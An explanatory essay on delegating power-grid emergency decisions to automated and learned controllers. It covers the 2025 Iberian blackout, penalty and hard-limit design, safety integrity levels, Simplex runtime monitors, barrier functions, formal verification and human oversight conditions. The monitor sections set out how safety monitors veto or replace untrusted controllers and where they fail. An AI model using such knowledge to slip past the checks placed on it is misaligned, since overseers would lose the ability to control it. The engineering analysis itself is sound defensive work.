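A controller could learn in a simulator which feeders to disconnect. It could take in voltage, solar output and the state of each hospital's generator, so it might respond to more of the relevant reasons than any relay. But good average results don't show which facts it is responding to. If most of the simulated shortages happened on winter evenings, training may have produced a controller that cuts more power when it is dark.

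Engineers can use pairs of cases to test whether a controller responds to morally relevant facts. In one pair, the grid's state is the same except that the hospital's generator changes from working to broken. If the hospital's circuit was next to be disconnected, the controller's choice should change. In another pair, only the time of day differs, and the choice should stay the same. Passing many such tests is good evidence about how the controller will behave in similar conditions and weaker evidence about other conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't rule out probabilistic systems, but they ask for a reasonable threshold of reliability, which somebody has to set for each purpose.

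The tracing condition requires people to understand a controller's capabilities and effects. Nobody can understand the learned controller by reading it, but people can learn some of what they need from tests. An engineer who knows where the controller has failed, and uses it only in conditions where it has worked, could fairly claim to meet the condition. Knowing only its average score would not be enough, and the engineer would need to check the controller again after each retraining. The relay is therefore much easier to trace, though the learned controller might eventually do better on tracking.

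Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their account leaves some large questions open, including which reasons are relevant, whose reasons they should be and how much responsiveness is enough. Meeting both conditions also doesn't make a system good, since a load-shedding order under excellent human control could still deliberately spare the streets where ministers live.

One remedy, which people arguing about rules tend to overlook, is to change the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control on a road that keeps cyclists out. Giving a hospital its own feeder, or having staff test its generator regularly, likewise removes a hard case that the relay would otherwise handle badly.

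### Decisions that perhaps nobody should delegate

Some people would reject all of this for the gravest decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report the view that it is wrong in principle to let a machine control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced the machine is. The Holy See has put forward this view about weapons. Because the objection is one of principle, making the machine more accurate would not answer it.

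Suppose a river is rising and the only way to save a city is to open a dike and flood a district where people live. An official who gives that order can understand what the residents will lose. She can hesitate, hear objections and refuse, and the residents can later demand an explanation from her. Software might give the same order with fewer mistakes, but no person would have considered the residents' loss or be answerable for the decision. Some residents would feel, with reason, that the state had treated them as objects.

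This argument for requiring a human decision can't be right about every decision that may kill. Load shedding may kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home. But if an operator had to approve it, the approval would come almost a minute too late, and the grid would collapse, cutting off power to the same patient and everyone else.

A defender can reply that the objection is to delegating the weighing of lives, and that a relay does no such weighing. On that reading, engineers may install relays but not a controller that works out, during the flood, which of two towns to give up. This position is more plausible, but harder to apply than it sounds.

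Moral limits are hard to write in advance partly because it can be hard to tell where a decision is made. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a study of three cases from social care, aviation and road vehicles, describes software that an English local authority used to pick out older people at risk of falling. Call-centre staff then phoned them and arranged help. The software determined who went on the call list, though the project team reminded one another that it didn't decide anyone's care. In the same way, if software shortlists three districts for flooding and a minister picks one, the software has already ruled out flooding any district not on the list.

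A person who is to make the gravest decisions also needs enough time and information to decide, rather than just approve a recommendation. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* gives the example of recruiters at Amazon who had too many applicants and too little time to do much more than follow a scoring program, which turned out to be biased against women. A minister with ninety seconds and a recommended option might be in much the same position.

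### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids is a good test of these positions because the automatic equipment followed its settings and the grids still failed. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, as Digital Substation reports.

The problem was voltage. An alternating-current grid carries the power that customers use and also reactive power, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long lines supply it when they are lightly loaded. To hold the voltage down, grid operators connect large coils called shunt reactors when needed and rely on generators that absorb reactive power.

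The timeline below comes mainly from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the 49 experts who investigated for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | Voltage in Spain begins to vary significantly |
| Before 12:32 | Operators damp oscillations on the grid by an agreed procedure, which also raises the voltage, though it stays within the permitted range |
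| 12:32 | Voltage starts to climb quickly; about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity is connected |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia drops out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected |
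| By 12:33:30 | Voltage has collapsed to zero |

The three large losses in the table total 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds, roughly what Britain lost in August 2019. Britain's grid recovered after one stage of load shedding. In Spain, each generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so losing it raised the voltage and tripped the next one.

The frequency fell because so much generation had been lost, and the relays responded by cutting demand. That was the right response to a shortage of generation, but by then the shortage was being caused by high voltage. Cutting demand couldn't bring back the generators or stop high voltage from disconnecting more of them. It also disconnected customers' equipment that was absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, both of which tend to raise voltage. Low frequency no longer reliably tracked whether disconnecting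 some customers would save the others.

Load shedding can also fail in the situation it was designed for. On 4 July 2025, part of the Czech grid was cut off from its neighbours and had far more demand than generation. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the area collapsed immediately. The Czech relays faced a real shortage that was too large for them to correct, whereas the Iberian relays shed load when the underlying problem was not a shortage.

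#### Foresight, engineering or rules?

Most of the conditions behind the Iberian blackout were familiar, although ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes it as the first of its kind. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators' protection disconnected them. According to EPRI, an American electricity research institute, the Spanish operator's plan for 2021 to 2026 called for a minimum number of large conventional generators to stay in service. EPRI could not tell whether the operator had met that requirement on the day. People had not foreseen the combination of these conditions, a failure of the sort Sharma and Pursiainen describe, where the knowledge exists but nobody treats it as a danger.

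The evidence for an engineering failure is stronger. Operators switched Spain's shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage was low earlier that day, and when it rose sharply they didn't have time to connect the rest, which left about 42 per cent of the capacity unused. A human decision was part of the problem, and an automatic rule might have helped. The investigators say the remedies they recommend are already technically available.

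Some written rules were also poor. Most renewable generators in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not adjust when the voltage changed, and they absorbed less when they cut their output. NESO notes that they had no duty to regulate voltage dynamically, at a time when renewables supplied 82 per cent of generation. Conventional generators did have to help control voltage, but they only had to stay close to a target at least 75 per cent of the time. The rule didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for breaking it. Some power stations did not meet this standard, and one that met it all year could still have contributed nothing during the 20 seconds that mattered.

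None of this shows that rules as such were to blame. Load shedding began 22 seconds after the first large loss of generation, too soon for any expert, however sensitive to the details, to diagnose a kind of collapse Europe had never seen. Blocking the relays would probably not have saved the grid either. The grid needed a different automatic response, one that acted earlier and on voltage.

Fuller's point holds up, however. The frequency was low enough that the load-shedding rule clearly applied, but shedding load no longer served its purpose. Engineers who had examined only borderline frequencies would never have found the problem. Hart might add that the investigators' advice to modernise emergency plans for fast voltage changes is another rule based on the last blackout.

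### Defaults, exceptions and revision

One reply to Hart is to choose a default that is acceptable in every situation. Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that a car facing an unavoidable crash should always brake in a straight line, because swerving is always riskier given how tyres grip and how little the car's sensors can establish. If that is correct, programmers don't have to rank passengers and pedestrians, and the default covers even crashes nobody has imagined.

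A default of this kind worked during the Iberian blackout. When Spain fell out of step with France, protection equipment opened the lines between them. This was right whatever the cause of Spain's failure, because two grids that are out of step can't safely stay connected. Apart from a small area of France near the border, the rest of Europe was almost unaffected. Load shedding, by contrast, depends on a particular diagnosis. Defaults can cover only some of the decisions in running a national grid, because a grid can't brake to a halt as a vehicle can without causing the disaster it is trying to avoid.

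Another reply is to leave room for exceptions. Bix (1991) points out in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart thought open texture was an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule sensibly in situations its drafters did not foresee. Legislators use this deliberately when they require "reasonable care" and let courts work out what that means, or when they set a broad standard and have a specialist body write the details for each industry. But a court can take months, and in a relay an exception is another condition that somebody has to think of beforehand, such as one that blocks load shedding when the voltage is too high.

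Extra conditions can misfire. An exception is worth adding when

w × harm avoided > (1 − w) × f × harm caused

where w is the share of activations in which the original rule would do harm, and f is how often the exception wrongly blocks the rule in the remaining cases. The formula assumes that the exception catches every harmful case. Suppose load shedding is harmful once in 100 activations. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, f has to be below about 1 per cent. But wrongly blocking load shedding in a real shortage could bring down the whole grid. If that is ten times as bad, f has to be below about 0.1 per cent, and a voltage sensor might not be that reliable. So a crude rule can be better than a refined one even when everyone knows the crude rule is sometimes wrong.

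People can also revise the rules on a schedule. Nyholm and Smids mention that programmers can update crash software over time, whereas the trolley problem happens once. Spain's rules for renewable generators made more sense when there were few such generators, and a regular review might have caught the change before the blackout. *Modern system, modern rules* (Kritzinger, 2026), a comment on the blackout's anniversary, calls for new approaches to stability on a grid that is changing quickly. Revision works well for slow changes like this, which people can measure as they happen. It helps much less with an event that has not happened before, and the old setting stays in force between reviews.

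### Narrow protection and broad discretion

How far these arguments apply depends on what the machine is allowed to do. Hart himself thought fixed rules work well where one consideration nearly always outweighs the rest. The law can forbid killing outright, with a short list of exceptions, because few circumstances change how people judge it. One consideration also dominates when a machine clears a short circuit or separates two grids that are out of step, and load shedding is a similar case. Sometimes the exact content of a rule hardly matters as long as everyone follows the same one, as with driving on the left. Whether the first stage of load shedding starts at 48.8 or 48.7 hertz is partly a choice of this kind.

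The case for deciding these narrow protective actions in advance is very strong. The objection to delegation fails because waiting for a person amounts to doing nothing. Dancy's argument then supports only a practical requirement that engineers look for conditions in which the usual action does harm, such as a district exporting power or a grid with excessive voltage. Tracing still matters because someone has to understand each setting and accept responsibility for it.

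Hart's and Dancy's arguments have real force when a controller has broad discretion. Suppose it shares out scarce power for three days among homes, hospitals, factories and gas compressors. Fuel runs low, patients move and roads close, so a fact that justified a cut on Monday may count against it on Wednesday. People also have time to act on those arguments here, though they can still set outer limits beforehand, such as a maximum number of hours without heating for any district. Within those limits, an official with the authority and enough information to make the hard choices properly should make them. The case against delegating these choices to the controller is most convincing when they involve knowingly sacrificing some people for others.

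The hardest decisions involve many options and almost no time, as when a learned controller has two seconds to choose which of thousands of feeders to disconnect. A person cannot decide that quickly, and the controller is difficult to check because it has so many possible choices. People can narrow the task by approving a list of feeders and a maximum cut in advance, so that the controller decides only how much to disconnect and when. This would give up some of the benefit of a controller that can find better combinations than its designers could. It would also fail in an emergency if the only good action had been left off the list.

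## Turning limits into rules the machine must obey

A list of approved feeders restrains a controller only if the software or wiring stops it from choosing others. Engineers can penalize the controller for breaking a limit or make the forbidden action unavailable.

### Penalties and hard limits

Suppose an optimiser searches for the cheapest way to relieve an overloaded line. Cutting a clinic's feeder would save 100 compared with the next best option, and engineers have set a penalty of 80 for cutting it. The optimiser cuts the feeder because doing so still saves 20 after the penalty. A penalty of 120 would keep the clinic's power on in this case, but not on a day when cutting the feeder saved 130. A hard limit rules out cutting the feeder, however much that would save.

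Designers of learned controllers often use penalties because they are easy to add. The controller loses points for each violation during training, and the designer chooses how many. According to *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026), violations continue if the penalty is too small, and the controller becomes overcautious if it is too large. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of building control, notes that penalties give no hard guarantee that each decision will obey the limits. A controller trained for a high total score can accept an occasional violation if it gains enough points elsewhere.

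Some training programs adjust the penalty automatically, raising it as long as violations continue. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated grid where the controller decides every half hour which of 54 generators to run.

| Method | Cost per day | Time with an overloaded line | Time short of reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, no penalties | £1.58 million | 36% | 7% |
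| Cheapest generators first | £2.89 million | 12% | 1% |
| Learned controller, self-adjusting penalties | £3.50 million | 6% | 0% |
| Every generator on | £4.34 million | 3% | 0% |

The penalties more than doubled the cost, ended the reserve shortages and removed about five-sixths of the overloads. Some overloads remained even when every generator was running, so the network itself may be part of the cause. When the researchers cut line capacity to 85 per cent, the controller with penalties overloaded the lines 16 per cent of the time. As the controller without penalties trained, its costs fell but overloads and shortages became more frequent.

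Other results for penalties are mixed. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), the rate of voltage violations was 1.5 to 4.3 per cent when the grid was left alone, and below 0.5 per cent under a controller trained with a safety cost. But in another of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the controller with self-adjusting penalties broke voltage limits more often than the one without them.

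Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) got similarly disappointing results in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they built with French, British and German grid operators. Controllers had to keep a simulated grid running for a month. On the smallest grid, with 14 substations, the best ordinary learned controller lasted 74 per cent of the month on average. Versions trained with self-adjusting penalties struggled to control the grid at all and overloaded lines more severely. The ordinary controller lasted 99 per cent of the month when it was given a fixed rule that human operators use, which is to do nothing while every line is below 95 per cent of its capacity. The rule was not enough on larger grids, where no controller in the main results lasted even a third of the month on average.

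### When every option breaks a limit

An optimiser with only hard limits can run out of permitted actions. Suppose a grid must shed 5 megawatts within seconds, and engineers have set three limits. The grid must not be left short of power, no clinic without backup may lose its supply, and no home may be off for more than four hours in a day. Only three options remain:

| Option | Shortage left | Clinics cut without backup | Homes taken past four hours |
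|---|---|---|---|
| Cut nothing | 5 MW | 0 | 0 |
| Cut feeder D | 0 MW | 1 | 0 |
| Cut feeder E | 0 MW | 0 | 2,000 |

Each option breaks a limit, so the optimiser returns no solution. Meanwhile the frequency keeps falling, which has the same effect as choosing the option in the first row.

Ranking the limits avoids this. The program first keeps only the options that break the top limit least, then compares those on the next limit, and considers cost last. It cuts feeder E if the order is shortage, clinics, homes, but feeder D if homes rank above clinics. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

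A strict ranking can give absurd results when limits are a matter of degree. If cutting E left a shortage of 0.01 megawatts, the program would cut the clinic instead to avoid that shortage. Engineers can add a tolerance, for example by treating any shortage below 0.1 megawatts as zero, but someone then has to justify the tolerance too.

Very large penalties can imitate a ranking of harms. Electricity dispatch programs commonly allow some limits to be broken for a very large penalty, so that they can always return a schedule. But if the penalty is 1,000 for cutting power to a clinic and 1 for cutting power to a home, the program will cut off the clinic to spare 2,000 homes. Penalties preserve the ranking only while the lower-ranked harms add up to less than the higher-ranked one, and their total is most likely to exceed it in a large emergency.

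### How reliable a safety function has to be

Equipment that enforces a limit can fail, so engineers also have to decide how often that is acceptable. The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety functions, each a combination of sensor, logic and switch or valve that makes equipment safe when a particular danger appears. The standard defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that the plant needs no more than about once a year, they are:

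| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Functions in frequent or constant use have hourly limits instead, ranging from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at the bottom of level 1 to one in a billion hours at the top of level 4. On the table's scale, the Maeslant barrier's current requirement of 1 failure in 100 requests is on the border between levels 1 and 2.

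The required level follows from the acceptable risk:

acceptable chance of failure = acceptable rate of harm / rate of dangerous events

Suppose a pump at a water plant starts overdosing a chemical once in 10 years, and the company will accept an overdose reaching customers once in 5,000 years. The automatic cut-off may then fail once in every 500 times it is needed, which is level 2.

Suppose the cut-off valve sticks once in 50 years and only a test reveals it. With yearly tests, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that it is stuck when an overdose starts is about 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100, which is five times too high. Monthly tests reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,200, which leaves some room for faults in the sensor and the logic. The company's limit on harm to customers therefore determines how often staff must test the valve, and a manager who later cuts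 the tests to save money loosens that limit, perhaps without knowing it.

Software doesn't wear out like a valve, so failure rates suit it less well, and the standard mainly requires stricter design and testing methods at higher levels. For a learned controller, that mostly means testing. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and about 30,000 for once in 10,000. A simulator can run that many, but the results are useful only if the simulated emergencies resemble real ones. It is usually easier to give the safety function to something simple and keep the learned controller out of it.

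### Monitors that can take over

A runtime monitor is a simple, checked program that blocks or replaces a complex controller's action when it would break a limit. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers devised to try out new controllers on equipment where a mistake could be dangerous. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. The safe controller doesn't have to do everything the high-performance one does, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). On a railway, for example, a learned controller might reschedule a hundred trains while the safe controller can only stop them.

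The switching rule is the difficult part, and engineers have to design it for each use. The monitor must hand control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system within its limit. Suppose the water in a tank must not rise above 10 metres, and a learned controller can fill it at up to 0.5 metres per minute. The backup closes the inlet valve, which takes two minutes, and up to 0.5 metres of water enters while it closes. The monitor checks the level once a minute, so another 0.5 metres could enter between checks. It therefore has to hand over at 9 metres. If it waited until 9.8 metres, the level could pass 10 metres even if the backup worked correctly.

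The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this only once the system is safe and stable. For the tank, that might mean waiting until the level has fallen to 8 metres, so that control doesn't pass back and forth every minute.

Several monitors can also interfere with one another. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) warns that assurance becomes much harder when separately guarded controllers interact. If two neighbouring districts each protect their own lines by pushing power onto the other's, each district's monitor may approve every step while the lines between them overload.

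### Barrier functions

Handing over all control at 9 metres is crude, since it stops the learned controller from using the top of the tank. A barrier function lets the controller keep working but slows it down as it approaches the limit. In words, the remaining margin may shrink by no more than a fixed share of itself each minute. In symbols, let h be the margin, which is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side of it:

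dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and α is a rate constant that engineers choose.

For the tank, the margin h is 10 metres minus the level. At 9 metres, h is 1. With α at 0.2 per minute, the margin may shrink, and the level rise, by at most 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 metres per minute. If the learned controller proposes a rise of 0.5 metres per minute, the filter cuts it to 0.2. The limit falls to 0.1 at 9.5 metres and to zero at 10. Below 7.5 metres the limit is above 0.5, so the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Starting from 9 metres, the level can reach at most about 9.63 metres after five minutes and 9.86 after ten, and it never passes 10.

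The filter needs the current level, a correct model of how the tank responds, and an action that satisfies the condition. It doesn't need the controller's reason for proposing 0.5. If heavy rain raises the level by 0.3 metres per minute and no valve can stop it, no action satisfies the condition at 9 metres. The filter also has to act often enough. If it set the rate at 9 metres and didn't check again for ten minutes, the level would reach 11 metres.

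Simulations of grid frequency show the same weaknesses. In *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026) applied a barrier function to inverters, the electronics that connect batteries and solar panels to the grid. Their filters use only local measurements to adjust each inverter's power as the frequency nears a limit. These inverters follow conventional control rules, so the test doesn't directly show how the filters would perform with learned controllers, but the physics would be the same.

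After a sudden rise in demand on a standard model grid, the frequency fell below its lower limit without the filters but stayed above it with them. When the researchers capped the power available from the inverters, the frequency at one of them broke the limit despite the filter. A barrier function can therefore command a battery to deliver more power, but it only works if enough battery capacity is installed. The filters also had to react quickly. The simulations showed no violations for filter time constants up to about 12 milliseconds, but violations appeared and grew with slower filters. They appeared sooner in the detailed simulation than in the simplified model used to design the filters.

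*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) combines a filter with a proof made beforehand. Engineers today mostly simulate a handful of failures and check whether frequency and voltage stay within bounds, which leaves out every failure they did not pick. For a given range of starting conditions and disturbances, the proof instead calculates an outer boundary around everything the grid could do and checks that this boundary stays within the limits. It applies only while the grid behaves smoothly, between events such as a switch opening or a device hitting its maximum. The Iberian blackout of 2025 was largely a series of switches opening, so such a proof would not have covered its most critical seconds.

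### Tests on learned grid controllers

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) added a monitor to a learned controller that switches power lines. Before each action, the monitor simulated the next step and blocked the action if it would overload a line, in which case the controller did nothing. Malik then disconnected a line and measured how many steps the grid survived, up to 200. A peak loading above 1 means a line exceeded its limit.

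| Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no monitor | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned, with monitor | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level controller, with monitor | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The monitor tripled survival, but lines still exceeded their limits. A veto stops the controller from making things worse, but it can't relieve an overload that the lost line has already caused, so doing nothing is a poor backup. The two-level controller chose from a short list of switching actions that Malik had approved beforehand. Its monitor intervened only once in four runs, so the approved list probably explains most of its success.

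On a larger grid without the forced outage, the ordinary controller survived every run, with or without the monitor. The monitor issued nearly 19 vetoes per run, but average peak loading was higher with it (0.91) than without it (0.88). These results are weak evidence because Malik ran only 20 stress tests and the paper still contains drafting notes.

In *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026) ran a more thorough test on a model of a local network. Such networks carry power on three sets of wires, which homes and solar panels load unevenly. The learned controller moves power between the sets every three minutes and has to keep the voltage within 3 per cent of normal. A formula adjusts each action the controller proposes to stay within the hard limit of what the equipment can physically do. A second learned program checks the proposal against the voltage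 limit, and if it fails, a learned backup supplies a replacement.

The researchers trained the system on 56 days of data and tested it on 3,840 decisions from eight other days. Their violation index multiplies the total size of the violations by their average number. The system scored 0.006, compared with 0.076 for the best rival and 35 for the worst. It also performed its task better than the rivals, scoring 0.957 against 0.935 for the next best. A full optimiser scored 0.989, about 3 per cent higher than the learned system, but it took 11 to 25 minutes to plan a day and often found no answer.

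The safety guarantee is less convincing than the scores. Hussain and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe action is no higher than the checker's error rate, but they assume that the backup's replacement action would always pass the check, and the program carries out that action unchecked. The error rate also holds only for conditions like those in the data. Nobody can read the controller, the checker or the backup, whereas a classic monitor is simple enough for an engineer to read.

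Hussain and colleagues' results are also hard to compare with their guarantee. The guarantee is about the probability of a violation at each step, but their index combines the size and number of violations, so a reader can't tell from 0.006 how often the voltage broke its limit. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* recommends reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

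In theory, enforcing a safety limit need not reduce performance more than the limit requires. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller can still learn the best safe behaviour in the long run if the safety filter is permissive enough. The filter has to block actions that lead to situations with no safe way out, but blocking much more than that reduces performance. Avoiding this requires an accurate model of the grid, which is hard to get for rare emergencies.

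### Checking the software of the Maeslant barrier

Engineers can also try to prove that a program obeys its rules in every situation it could meet. Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*. BESW is the software that moves the Maeslant barrier, and Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace it. A separate program decides when to close the barrier. BESW then runs the pumps, valves and dock doors that let the gates float out and sink.

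The researchers translated the design document, which contains about 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a mathematical model of about 5,000 lines. The model has roughly 500 trillion possible states, far too many to test individually. They then wrote 40 properties in a logical language. One requires the software to treat a dock door as open exactly when at least two of its sensors report it open. For each property, a checking program took no more than forty minutes to work out whether any sequence of events in the model could break it.

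Of the 40 properties, 36 held immediately and three held after the researchers reworded them. Experts on the barrier had left a condition out of one of those three to test whether the method would detect the omission. The last property was fundamentally wrong. It required the dock pumps to stay off if a gate was badly positioned, but this requirement came from an older specification and the software no longer worked that way.

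A failed check therefore shows that the rule and the design conflict, and people have to find out which is wrong. In these four cases, the rule was wrong. But while building the model, the researchers also found a fault in the design document. If some pumps broke down, the software could run more pumps at once than the electricity supply allowed. Rijkswaterstaat treats that document as authoritative, and nobody had formally checked it before.

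Proofs of this kind cover safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. A flood barrier needs both, because a barrier that never moved would satisfy every rule against moving wrongly.

### What a proof leaves open

Beers and colleagues checked a model of the design, and the running code could still differ from it. They mention an earlier study of the part of the barrier's decision software that detects excessive water levels, which found discrepancies between the code and its mathematical specification. To keep the model manageable, they used only a few representative water levels and left out some combinations of broken pumps and valves. They also assumed that the decision program gives its orders in a sensible sequence. The design document itself would let a gate start moving out while the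 dock door was still shut.

Even if the code matched the model exactly, the software would still depend on its sensors. If the gauge in the tank reads 0.3 metres low, a perfect filter that holds the reading at 10 metres will let the water reach 10.3. Engineers can lower the limit to 9.7 metres to allow for this, though the tank will then store less. They can also give the monitor its own gauge, so that one fault doesn't affect both the monitor and the controller it checks. Filters for grid frequency also need the rate at which the frequency is changing, and calculating that from a noisy measurement can amplify the noise, as *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) explains. Smoothing the signal takes time, and the filter has only milliseconds to act.

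The rule itself may also be wrong. The Iberian load-shedding relays operated as set while the grid collapsed, and a proof that they would do so would have been correct. Provers can detect rules that contradict the design or each other, but they cannot show that 48.8 hertz is the wrong figure or that voltage was the quantity to monitor. Engineers learn that from grid studies, accidents and people who know what the rule was for.

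### Moral aims that are hard to measure

All these methods need a quantity that a sensor or a database can supply. Some moral aims can be measured directly. For example, a controller can count the hours each district has been without power and end the outage at four. Other aims need a substitute measure, which may leave out what people cared about.

| Aim | What a machine can count | What the count leaves out |
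|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies because of a power cut | Registered medical equipment on each circuit | Patients who never registered |
| Districts share the burden fairly | Hours without power in each district | How badly each household needs power |
| People agree to the risk they bear | Signed contracts | Whether they had a real alternative |
| People are treated with respect | Warnings sent before a cut | Whether anyone considered their situation |

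Better data would improve the first two rows. A company could search for unregistered patients or ask households what they need, though that means collecting sensitive information. Stand-ins can also change people's behaviour. A company that pays a fine for each registered patient it disconnects has a reason to make registration difficult, which would lower the count while making patients less safe.

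Consent and respect are harder to turn into rules because they depend on how people made the decision. Two companies could cut power to the same street for the same two hours, one after consulting the residents and the other because it expected them not to complain. Every reading on the grid would be identical, so no limit on the controller could allow one cut and forbid the other.

When there is time, a person can supply some of what is missing from the numbers. Mussi and colleagues describe railway controllers checking an AI system's proposals against information the system lacks. A controller might know that a late train is carrying people to a funeral. Load shedding happens too fast for such checks, so the company has to act on these aims before and after the event. It can publish the order of disconnection and consult the districts that would be cut off early. After a cut, it can explain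 the decision and compensate those affected.

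## Supervising the system while it runs

Load-shedding decisions happen within seconds, too fast for anyone in a control room to check them. A supervisor can still be on the loop by judging whether the next hour looks riskier than the last and, if it does, changing the limits before anything fails. With a storm approaching, a grid operator can buy more fast reserve, start another power station, or reduce the output of the largest one so that losing it would do less harm.

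### What to watch when single decisions are too fast

A trend can show that a grid is unsettled without showing whether its voltage will rise or fall. Voltage in Spain began to vary two hours before the Iberian grid collapsed in April 2025, which was long enough to connect more shunt reactors. But the voltage had also been low that day, and reactors make low voltage worse.

Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Suppose a pipe below a water tank starts to leak, and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further each day to keep the level at 8 metres. The level stays there until the valve is fully open, and then it drops. A supervisor who watches the valve as well as the level would have days of warning.

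Operating conditions matter most for learned controllers, which engineers have tested only over a certain range. If the tests covered afternoons with up to 60 per cent solar power and tomorrow's forecast is 75 per cent, the supervisor can lower the limit on how much load the controller may shed from 300 megawatts to 100, or replace the controller with a fixed rule for the afternoon.

Drift, a slow change in how well a system performs, usually shows up in counts of events such as vetoes. Suppose a runtime monitor normally vetoes a controller's action twice a day. If vetoes occur independently, seven or more in one day would happen by chance about once in 220 days. One such day is reason to check the logs, and two in the same week are good reason to tighten the limits until engineers find the cause.

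Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs together and then retrain or redesign the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing regulations and contracts. With very fast equipment, most of the useful human work is systemic, and the people on shift need a quick way to reach the engineers who can change the software. Gaube and colleagues also point out that a supervisor must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The veto count, for example, might go to an engineer's server instead of the control room, go unnoticed among 300 other alarms, or be mistaken for an ordinary effect of bad weather.

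### Testing a grid operator against four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person can do this only under four conditions, which they call causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A grid operator can't stop a relay that will open in three seconds, but can do a good deal to change how likely it is to open in the next hour. Operators can also lose this power, as the Spanish operators did when they had no time left to connect their remaining reactors. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. An override that is available for two seconds but takes four to press is also a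 pseudo-option.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, though not necessarily everything, to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. British operators can see the frequency and the flows on the main lines, but in 2019 nobody was recording the small generators closely enough to predict how much relief a stage of load shedding would bring. The operators therefore meet this condition only in part, and training would not help because they lack the data.

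To have self-control, a person must be able to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can a boring job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. A grid operator on a quiet night shift faces the same problem.

Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Few grid operators want a blackout, but intentions can conflict in less obvious ways. If a manager questions every pound spent on reserve but never asks about the remaining risk, an operator will gradually learn to buy less reserve.

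Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An operator who lacked the power or knowledge to prevent a failure therefore should not be blamed for it. People in that position seem to sense this. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

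The four conditions can each be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each is enough. A company could claim to meet all four without measuring any of them.

### How well people monitor machines

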